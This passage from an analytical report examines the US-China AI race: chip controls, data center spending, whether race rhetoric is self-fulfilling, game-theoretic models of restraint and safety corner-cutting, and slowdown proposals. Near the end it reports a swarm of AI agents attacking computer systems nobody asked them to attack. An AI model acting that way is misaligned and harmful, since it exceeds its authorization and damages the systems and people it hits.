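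This weakens the claim that only Americans think in these terms, but it is only weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing. The *Qiushi* article was about danger and may reflect the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Company leaders have stronger reasons to promise self-improving AI, since they need to attract researchers and investors. Still, the companies' aims are becoming more like those of American labs, and Kahl's January 2026 essay came before most of this.

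The small gap between the best American and Chinese models is perhaps the most common objection to Kahl. VandeHei puts it at about half a year, and Graylin at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) says that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, largely closed it. These estimates differ too much to show whether China is speeding up. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* also quotes a security researcher who notes that China has models it has not released.

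Even if the gap between leading American and Chinese models were zero, it would be weak evidence about motives. A company that wants to sell coding assistants needs a strong general model just as much as one that wants AGI, and Chinese labs have kept close on a fraction of the American budget, partly by learning from what American labs had already shown to work. The small gap is evidence that the leading labs in both countries are building much the same thing, whatever their governments want it for.

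### A comparison of the two leaders

In the Brazilian journal *Revista de Estudos Internacionais*, "Pathways to Technological Hegemony", by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, looks for what the United States and China have in common. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which marks each case yes or no on several conditions, then looks for those that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome, in this case reaching the technological frontier. Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* lists five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, a dynamic private sector, military integration and dependence on foreign chips.

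The three researchers concluded that government investment and military integration were decisive and that no other condition was essential. For example, they scored the United States as dependent on foreign chip production, because it relies on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and China as less dependent. Since both countries lead, chip dependence could not decide which countries do.

That limited conclusion about chips is sound, because one leading country without a condition is enough to show that leading does not require it. The finding that government money matters is much weaker. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and two countries can cover only two of them. Both countries are also leading, so anything they share, such as nuclear weapons or a Pacific coastline, will look necessary. To show that government money matters, the researchers would need to include countries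 that are not leading and check whether they lack it. They acknowledge that future work should cover the European Union, Japan and India.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much each condition contributes. The US government put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defense in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. The United States therefore gets a yes for government investment, even though private investors put in more than 30 times as much. Including military spending would narrow the gap, but private investment would still be far larger.

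Above all, the study cannot show whether either country was reacting to the other, because it gives each country one set of scores, with no dates and no measure of what its rival was doing. The United States would get the same "yes" for military integration whether the Pentagon feared China's army, had learned from the war in Ukraine, or was responding to lobbying by its contractors. Scoring each country every year, on a scale instead of yes or no, would at least show whether one country's score tends to rise after the other's.

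### How much each explanation can carry

Estimating how much American data center spending would have grown anyway gives a rough upper limit on China's role. In Vanguard's series, the big companies spent $154 billion in 2023 and about $240 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure predates R1, and no comparable Chinese breakthrough had alarmed American companies by then. If spending had kept growing by 56 percent a year, it would have reached about $585 billion in 2026. The current estimate for that year is $777 billion, which leaves $192 billion, or a quarter of the total, to be explained by something else. If spending had instead kept rising by $86 billion a year, it would have reached only $412 billion, leaving nearly half of the total unexplained.

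The share of the build-up attributable to China is probably well below either figure, because the unexplained part also includes the effects of higher chip prices, better products, eager shareholders and American firms' reactions to each other. However, the calculation assumes that China did not contribute to the 2024 surge. Fear of China's AI plans may have contributed even then, but ChatGPT had just revealed a market and a competitor, which gave the companies a much more obvious reason to build.

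Chinese company spending is harder to attribute to particular causes because nobody has a reliable data series for it. Competition at home and the prospect of cloud revenue can explain why Alibaba and Tencent want more compute, and American controls help to explain why they don't have it. The country's growth problem can explain the Chinese state's adoption campaign, but not why the government keeps its own labs waiting for Nvidia chips. That must be mostly a reaction to Washington.

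Domestic and commercial motives explain American export controls least well, because many of the companies with sales at stake wanted weaker rules. Commercial interests may, however, help explain why Washington later loosened the controls. The rivalry therefore explains much of what the two governments do to each other's chip supply, but much less of what companies spend on data centers.

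## Testing whether talk of a race helps to create one

American officials presumably wrote chip rules against a rival in AI because they thought they had one. Critics believe that race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country must win, did much to convince them. Some also argue that this talk is creating the race it describes.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of process a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. The depositors can then point to the failure as proof that they were right.

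Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, because otherwise the people spreading it were describing a race that already existed. The resulting actions must also make the belief true. If American officials wrongly think that China is racing and pay for more data centers, but China does not respond, there is still no race.

### The links in the chain

For AI, the claim depends on five steps, and evidence could break any of them.

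| Link | What would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Race talk spreads | Race language takes up more of the news and of testimony before the rival's effort rises | It stays rare, or rises only after Chinese advances |
| Officials believe it | Private records show officials adopting the promoters' claims | Officials privately discount the talk, or already believed the same thing for other reasons |
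| Policy changes | Officials adopt measures they would not otherwise have adopted | The measures were already planned, or officials had other grounds for them |
| The rival notices and responds | Chinese effort rises beyond existing plans, and Chinese documents cite American talk or policy | Chinese plans continue unchanged |
| The response is taken as proof | American officials cite it as evidence that China was racing all along | They recognize it as a response to their own actions |

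The whole chain is less certain than any one link. If each of the five links had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have only a 17 percent chance of holding.

People often assert the full chain anyway. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, calls describing the competition as an arms race "a performative act" that helps produce it. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection warn that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfill itself.

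### When a false estimate comes true

A small change to Richardson's model shows what the chain needs in order to work. Suppose that country A reacts to what it thinks B has, and overestimates it by m units:

dx/dt = k(y + m) − ax + g

The error adds km units a year to A's build-up, just as a larger grievance would. If A overestimates B by 50 units in the example where both countries settle at 100, A instead settles at 160 and B at 140. A at first believed that B had 150 units when it had 100, so B has ended up adding 40 of the 50 units that A had imagined. But if B does not react to A, B stays at 33 however much A builds.

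In this version, both sides drift back to 100 once A corrects its estimate. A temporary mistake can do permanent damage if each side ignores its rival until the rival holds 60 units, as in the earlier example with two resting levels. Both sides are resting at 33 when A's analysts wrongly report that B has passed 60. A starts building, and B starts too once A passes 60. After three years A has 73 units and B has 55. If the analysts admit their mistake then, B still passes 60 about five months later, which gives A a real reason to keep building, and both end up at 100.

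### The missile gap

Something like this happened in the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962 at the latest. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to lower their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four.

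The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. He also said the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. The Soviet Union passed the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970, and American hawks later cited its build-up as evidence that Moscow had wanted superiority all along.

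This history is weakest on whether leaders believed in the missile gap. President Eisenhower had doubted it in office, and McNamara told reporters in February 1961, weeks after Kennedy took over, that he saw no sign of one. Most of the Minuteman build-up came later. By then Kennedy had promised a stronger defense, and the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got. The exaggerated threat seems to have contributed to the build-up more by making it politically risky to build fewer missiles than by fooling the people in charge. The Soviet response also has other explanations, including the humiliation of withdrawing missiles from Cuba in 1962.

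An exaggerated threat can have real effects, which can outlast the exaggeration. Talk of a race can have these effects even when officials don't believe it, if enough voters and legislators do.

### How the critics' argument developed

The academic case against race talk in AI owes a great deal to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration instead.

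Ó hÉigeartaigh made a much stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he wrote that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and remains one "in significant regards". He argued that many of the story's prominent promoters stood to gain from it through investment and looser regulation. He and Kristy Loke also wrote in The Wire China that companies used fear of Chinese AGI to lobby against oversight.

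*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the people who promoted the story of an AI race. Lu's article in Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, traces the story from 2017 through advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and the careers of officials. This method can show who promoted the story and what they asked for, but not what the government would have done without them.

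The article and the paper aren't independent sources. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the Tarbell Center, where she is a resident journalist. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two of the research organizations she says appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. These ties don't obviously push the argument in one direction, since Lu criticizes people and ideas that her funder supported. But the 2018 paper, the 2025 paper, the Wire China article and the 2026 paper all share an author, so they count as one line of argument rather than four separate findings.

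### How far race language has spread

CSET's *Mainframes* traces race language in more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan, so the plan can't have started this kind of talk. However, the researchers counted any contest, including a rivalry between two companies or a "battle for talent", so the 2015 peak may have had little to do with China.

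They also recorded why people used the language. Most uses were meant to explain the state of the world, but a growing share were meant to urge some change or criticize the framing itself. In the United States, the people who most often used it to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon. Elsewhere, they came from the French and Russian governments.

A later CSET study searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush, or as the end of work. By 2020 the competition frame appeared roughly as often as the other three combined. General newspapers had converged on it, while specialist foreign policy outlets had become more varied. CSET took this as a sign that the specialists' harder tone between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to everyone else. But more than 95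 percent of the articles used none of the four frames, and many were ordinary financial news.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, counted the same kind of language on Twitter and in the *New York Times* from 2017 to 2019.

| Source | AI messages or articles | Using the competition frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 189,640 | 4 percent |
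| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 187 | 13 percent |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 3,957 | 69 percent |

The newspaper's share is far higher than any CSET found, probably partly because a long article has more room for a matching phrase than a tweet or a market report. Shares like these are useful for following one source over time but not for comparing studies. The gap between Congress and the public is more informative because both were writing tweets. The competition frame appeared in about three times as large a share of tweets about AI by members of Congress as of those by the public.

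Schiff also tested whether public attention to AI leads attention in Congress or follows it, using a method closely related to the Granger tests used on publication shares. Public attention helped to predict later attention in Congress, but only for AI in general and for its economic benefits, not for competition. This is some evidence against the idea that members of Congress picked up race talk from voters, though 187 tweets over three years, about five a month, are too few to detect a modest effect.

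Industry is a more likely source of the race talk. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analyzed 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Companies always used the race metaphor with the same logic, while advocates and academics switched between many metaphors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, likewise found that industry witnesses often presented hostility between countries as part of how AI works.

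Comparable dates for China are harder to find. Liu and Widder compared American government texts and Reddit posts with articles on Xinhuanet and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They covered only the months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so their comparison can't show which country's officials took up race language first. A count of *People's Daily* articles that use race language, going back to 2012, would be a good start.

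### Whether officials believe it

The best experiment on officials tested only whether they would pay attention to messages about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information, and a control message only described the organization. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

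Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control message, and expert information did about as well. Messages about ethics and social harm worked as well as those about economics and geopolitics among legislators of both parties. If the idea of a race with China were especially compelling to politicians, the geopolitical messages should have done better. But clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator believes its contents, and state legislators don't write export controls.

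A more direct experiment would give everyone the same facts about Chinese AI, describe the situation as a race to only half of them, and then ask how much the government should spend or whether it should require safety tests. It would need about 1,560 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift in support from 50 to 55 percent. Congress has only 535 voting members, so researchers would have to study voters, staff or state legislators instead.

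The remaining evidence about the most important officials is what they said in private. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials came back to China, and that their top priority was keeping it from getting ahead in AI. This is good evidence that they sincerely believed they were in a race. It doesn't show whether they got that belief from talk of a race, because intelligence reports and years of disputes with Beijing could also have led them to it.

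At least one attempt to persuade officials failed. Lu cites a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

Other mistaken beliefs may have come from translation. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, noted on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Chinese has no articles. Some Americans read a line in the 2017 plan as a goal of becoming *the* leading AI power, but it could also mean becoming *a* leading one. She also pointed out that the plan's ambiguous term for AGI appeared in an obscure passage on basic research. Siegel added that translation is not her specialty. Even on the milder reading, China was announcing a large ambition, so the Americans would have misjudged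 only how large it was.

### Three attempts to change policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is the best candidate for an institution that turned race talk into policy. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was already advising the Pentagon when he began warning publicly about China in late 2017. According to Siegel, he essentially suggested creating the commission, which he then chaired. The commission's 2021 report called for more research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

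The controls came in October 2022. Lu cites a *WIRED* report that traced the key work on them to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission. But the Pentagon's AI request slightly more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, well short of fivefold. Washington seems to have taken the commission's advice on restricting China more quickly than its advice on spending. It had also been restricting Chinese telecom companies since 2018, so it might have imposed some chip controls without the commission.

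The second case is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged residents to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September but did not mention China in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. The race argument may have helped build opposition, or the companies' economic importance to California may have been enough without it.

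OpenAI used the same argument for a much longer list of requests in its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It invoked China in every policy proposal, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds similar language in Google's submission, in which the company described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. The final plan included faster construction and more government use, but President Trump had already made American dominance in AI an official goal that January, so OpenAI was addressing people who agreed with it. Its submission is therefore better evidence of how companies use race talk than of how that talk changes minds.

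Race talk also doesn't predict which policy a government will choose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that America must stay ahead of China and should therefore sell it fewer chips. Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. The Biden administration used the race to justify tightening export controls, and the Trump administration used it while loosening them. Since the same talk was used to support both policies, it probably doesn't decide policy by itself. Officials and companies seem to use it as a persuasive argument for things they also wanted for other reasons.

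### How China has responded

Chinese officials notice the talk. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down, but only as far as American companies could manage without losing their lead over China. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was responding to this kind of rhetoric when he complained about fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In the same article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that containing China was pushing safety aside in Washington. Industry analyst Ma Jihua said the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress.

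All of them have an interest in this argument. China would gain if Washington lifted its chip controls, and dismissing the race as an American obsession makes the controls look unreasonable. State newspapers also choose whom to quote. A paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, makes a more academic version of the case, arguing that AI still depends on supply chains, talent and research that cross borders, and that the race story creates incentives that conflict with safety. Chinese scholars may well believe this, but they also take little political risk by publishing it.

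Chinese state media are willing to rank countries in AI when China is ahead. Liu and Widder found that Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States.

A country can object to race talk without racing because of it. The studies of export controls found that Chinese firms changed suppliers and did more research in response to restrictions, which is evidence that they reacted to policy rather than to speeches. If race talk led to the restrictions, it would still be an indirect cause of the firms' response. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including over Taiwan.

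Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. If this effect is common, race talk in Washington could speed up Chinese AI by weakening the people who want to slow it down, even without new controls. Interviews with Chinese policy advisers before and after such announcements would test this better than one remark.

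American officials have treated Chinese progress as proof. R1 appeared on the day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Liu and Widder found that American officials responded to DeepSeek's efficiency by calling for faster construction of data centers, though it could have been an argument for building fewer. When officials draw the same conclusion from a rival's weakness and from its efficiency, new evidence can do little to correct them.

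In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná describes a loop in which American restrictions strengthen China's push for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. He also accepts that the underlying rivalry is real, which makes his account more believable than the claim that companies invented it.

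### Whether the talk only follows the facts

Defenders of race talk can reply that it describes something real. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and Xi Jinping has called innovation a battlefield. American alarm rose sharply after a Chinese lab came close to the frontier with R1. *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, a 2025 *Global Times* commentary, mocks Western fears but still attributes them to China's technological rise. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's stated goals.

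This reply is strong against the idea that lobbyists made up the competition, but much weaker as a defense of what they said about it. The missile gap also began with a real event, Sputnik, and a real Soviet missile program, but the numbers were wrong. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That is wrong for total spending, in which American companies are far ahead, and nobody has figures good enough to confirm it for government spending alone. The claim that China is racing to AGI is also doubtful, because the Chinese government has not clearly made AGI a national priority.

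A statistical test could separate the two explanations. Researchers would build a monthly index of race language in Congress and the press, another of the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and a third of American measures aimed at China. If race language still predicted new measures after they accounted for the gap, that would be evidence that the talk has some effect of its own. Monthly word counts since January 2017 already provide almost 120 observations, far more than any series on capital spending. The main limit is the number of measures, because Washington has made only a handful of major changes to its chip controls. Bills introduced in Congress would provide more data, though most never become law.

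For now, the evidence is strongest for the beginning and end of the chain. Race language is common in Washington, Chinese firms respond to American controls, and American officials cite Chinese progress as proof. The middle step, in which the talk changes what officials believe and do, is doubtful. The chip controls are the most plausible case, because people from the 2021 commission went on to help write them. The companies' spending on data centers is a weak case, because customers and competitors at home explain most of it. Historians could trace the missile gap because the archives eventually opened. Under American law, the public can begin requesting records from the Biden White House in January 2030, although many records on chip controls will probably stay classified for longer.

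## What each result would mean for agreements on AI safety

The two governments have to deal with the dangers of the AI competition before historians work out how it began, if they ever do. The five explanations for the build-up support different policies, and each policy can fail even if the explanation behind it is right.

### From explanation to policy

Reciprocal limits make the most sense if each country's effort drives the other's. In the earlier Richardson example, both countries settle at 100. If A alone halves its grievance term, A settles at 70 and B comes down to 80 without having agreed to anything. If B does the same, both settle at 50. But the limits have to cover the ways each side reacts to the other. The United States reacts to China mainly through chip controls, so a treaty on the size of data centers would leave most of the American reaction in place. Companies could also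 put the money they saved on data centers into better algorithms or military systems outside the treaty.

If only one country is reacting, its beliefs about the other matter most. American officials who overestimate China's effort might slow down if they had better information, and China could supply it without giving up any AI. The first atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes some of the American haste to uncertainty about Germany's progress, but it also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. Better information would do even less for China, which is reacting to chip rules that Washington publishes. China doesn't know what the next rules will be, so a promise that Washington could not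 easily reverse would help more than any data.

If the causes are domestic, each government could regulate its own companies without waiting for the other. But slowing a build-up could help a rival even if the rival didn't cause it. If American companies are building data centers only to beat each other, an American slowdown could still let Chinese labs catch up, and a government that cares about its lead might reject a safety rule for that reason.

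A common cause, such as technical progress, would push other countries forward too, so an agreement between two countries might only help a third. This problem is limited for now because the United States and China together have about 80 percent of the world's AI compute, but it would grow if developers kept finding ways to build strong models with less compute.

If talk of a race created the race, the obvious response is for governments to reassure each other. Speeches are weak reassurance, since a government that planned to race would give the same ones. A government could be more convincing by doing something that would hinder a country bent on racing, such as letting outsiders into its labs. Reassurance can also come too late, because a build-up that starts from a false estimate, as with the missile gap, can continue once the rival has really armed.

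### Two games with the same choices

Any agreement also depends on what each country would want if it were sure the other was holding back. Game theory has two standard models of this situation, shown in the tables below. Both tables list the American payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other restrains itself.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
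|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets one more point by racing, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
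|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this case, each country does better by doing what it expects the other to do, so either mutual restraint or a race can last once both sides expect it. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

In the assurance game, each country prefers to comply with an agreement if it is confident enough that the other will too. Inspections only have to raise confidence to that level, so they can be imperfect, and both countries have a reason to welcome them.

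In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that China is holding back gives the United States no reason to do the same, so inspections help only if a penalty follows. Suppose the two countries face the same choice every month. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3 a month, while a cheater gets 4 until the other side catches it and starts racing, and 2 from then on. A country gains by cheating only if the time left is less than twice the time it takes to detect. If detection takes six months, that means only in the last year. Both sides can see this coming, so the agreement may collapse well before then.

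If the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the other permanently, the other could no longer retaliate, and the threat of retaliation would lose its force as that point approached. If Arbel and Tokson are right that any lead is temporary, the threat can remain effective.

Which game the two countries are in depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose that winning with AI under control is worth 100 to a country, mutual restraint 60, and losing control of AI nothing. If racing while the other country holds back carries a 20 percent risk of losing control, it is worth 80 on average, and the country is tempted to race. If the risk is 50 percent, racing is worth only 50, and restraint is better. The two options are equal at a risk of 40 percent. Convincing research on the risk could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections would.

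Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence of it. Policymakers who dismiss it will put the risk far below 40 percent. Restraint also requires both governments to take the danger seriously. If Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and Beijing will then race too, even if it would have preferred mutual restraint.

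### How much safety rivals give up

Countries and companies can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

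The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Abandoning safety adds at most 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with neglecting safety. When μ is small, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

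The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The easiest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains seε/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

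s = μ/(en)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both make the denominator larger, so both lower safety.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the capability gap between the top two teams, Δ, determines the result. Let s be the leader's safety level. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which would also keep its payoff below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

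The next table gives the chance of a disaster in a race where μ is 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, because safety doesn't help it if it loses. When two teams know they are almost equally capable, the leader has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead.

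More information and more teams do not always raise the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if all teams know each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

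This model describes what happens to safety once a race is under way. It treats capability as luck, so it cannot explain why countries build data centers or how fast they build them.

### Whether rivals should know more about each other

The danger from shared information depends heavily on the assumption that any lead guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues replaced that assumption with a parameter for how decisive a lead is, so that a team slightly ahead is only somewhat more likely to win. This seems more realistic for AI, since a lab can improve its models with more compute or better algorithms, and nobody knows in advance how well either will work.

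A later study found that when capabilities are public, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut more corners. In a highly decisive race, the extra corner-cutting outweighs the benefit of reduced competition, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is often safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

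Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and every team has a reason to rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

American and Chinese labs know they are close, since anyone can compare the models that both sides have released. Estimates of the American lead range from about two months to half a year. If a lead of a few months could bring lasting dominance, being close and knowing it is the worst situation in either model of the race. Otherwise, openness probably does more good than harm.

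These results are about what rivals know of each other's capabilities. Neither paper shows that it is dangerous for rivals to know how careful the others are, which is what inspectors would need to find out. In practice, though, inspectors who check a lab's safety work will usually also learn how good its models are.

### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the most dangerous stage and get safety right. The Armstrong model partly supports him. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so it increases with the size of the lead, Δ.

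In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on a similar argument when he calls for a slowdown no larger than the American lead over China. His reason for the limit, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), is that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

The United States' lead looks too small for this. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead is half a year by the most generous estimate above. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or from a larger lead.

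Parrack (2026) proposes another solution in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. This matters more as AI takes over AI research, because more compute means more artificial researchers and more experiments at once. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. Even if five American companies split the American total evenly, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China. He also considers that export controls might fail, which would be harder to recover from.

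Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should not try to win the race at all, because it might lose, start a war or lose control of the AI. They point out that states have attacked rivals they feared were about to gain a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, since both countries have nuclear weapons and neither could be sure of destroying the other's program. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where a crisis could already lead to war.

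*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, as the case for racing assumes, then each country has a strong reason to use force to stop its rival from building it. The same problem arises if America plans to use its lead to work on safety. Beijing can't tell what the lead is for, and a lead large enough to make Americans feel safe would probably also look large enough to use against China.

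Attempts to enlarge the lead could also reduce safety by raising enmity. If the American lead is 0.4 on the Armstrong scale and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If tighter chip controls then raise the lead to 0.6 and enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.6. Nobody knows how much controls affect either number, but the example gives reason to doubt that a bigger lead always means more caution.

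The lead-for-safety argument is therefore a much stronger case for using the lead America already has than for trying to increase it. But no single company can use the national lead on its own. If Anthropic alone waited three months, OpenAI and Google could pass it, and the United States as a whole might be no more careful than before.

### The slowdown debate in Washington

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps to deal with this problem. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first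 step.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

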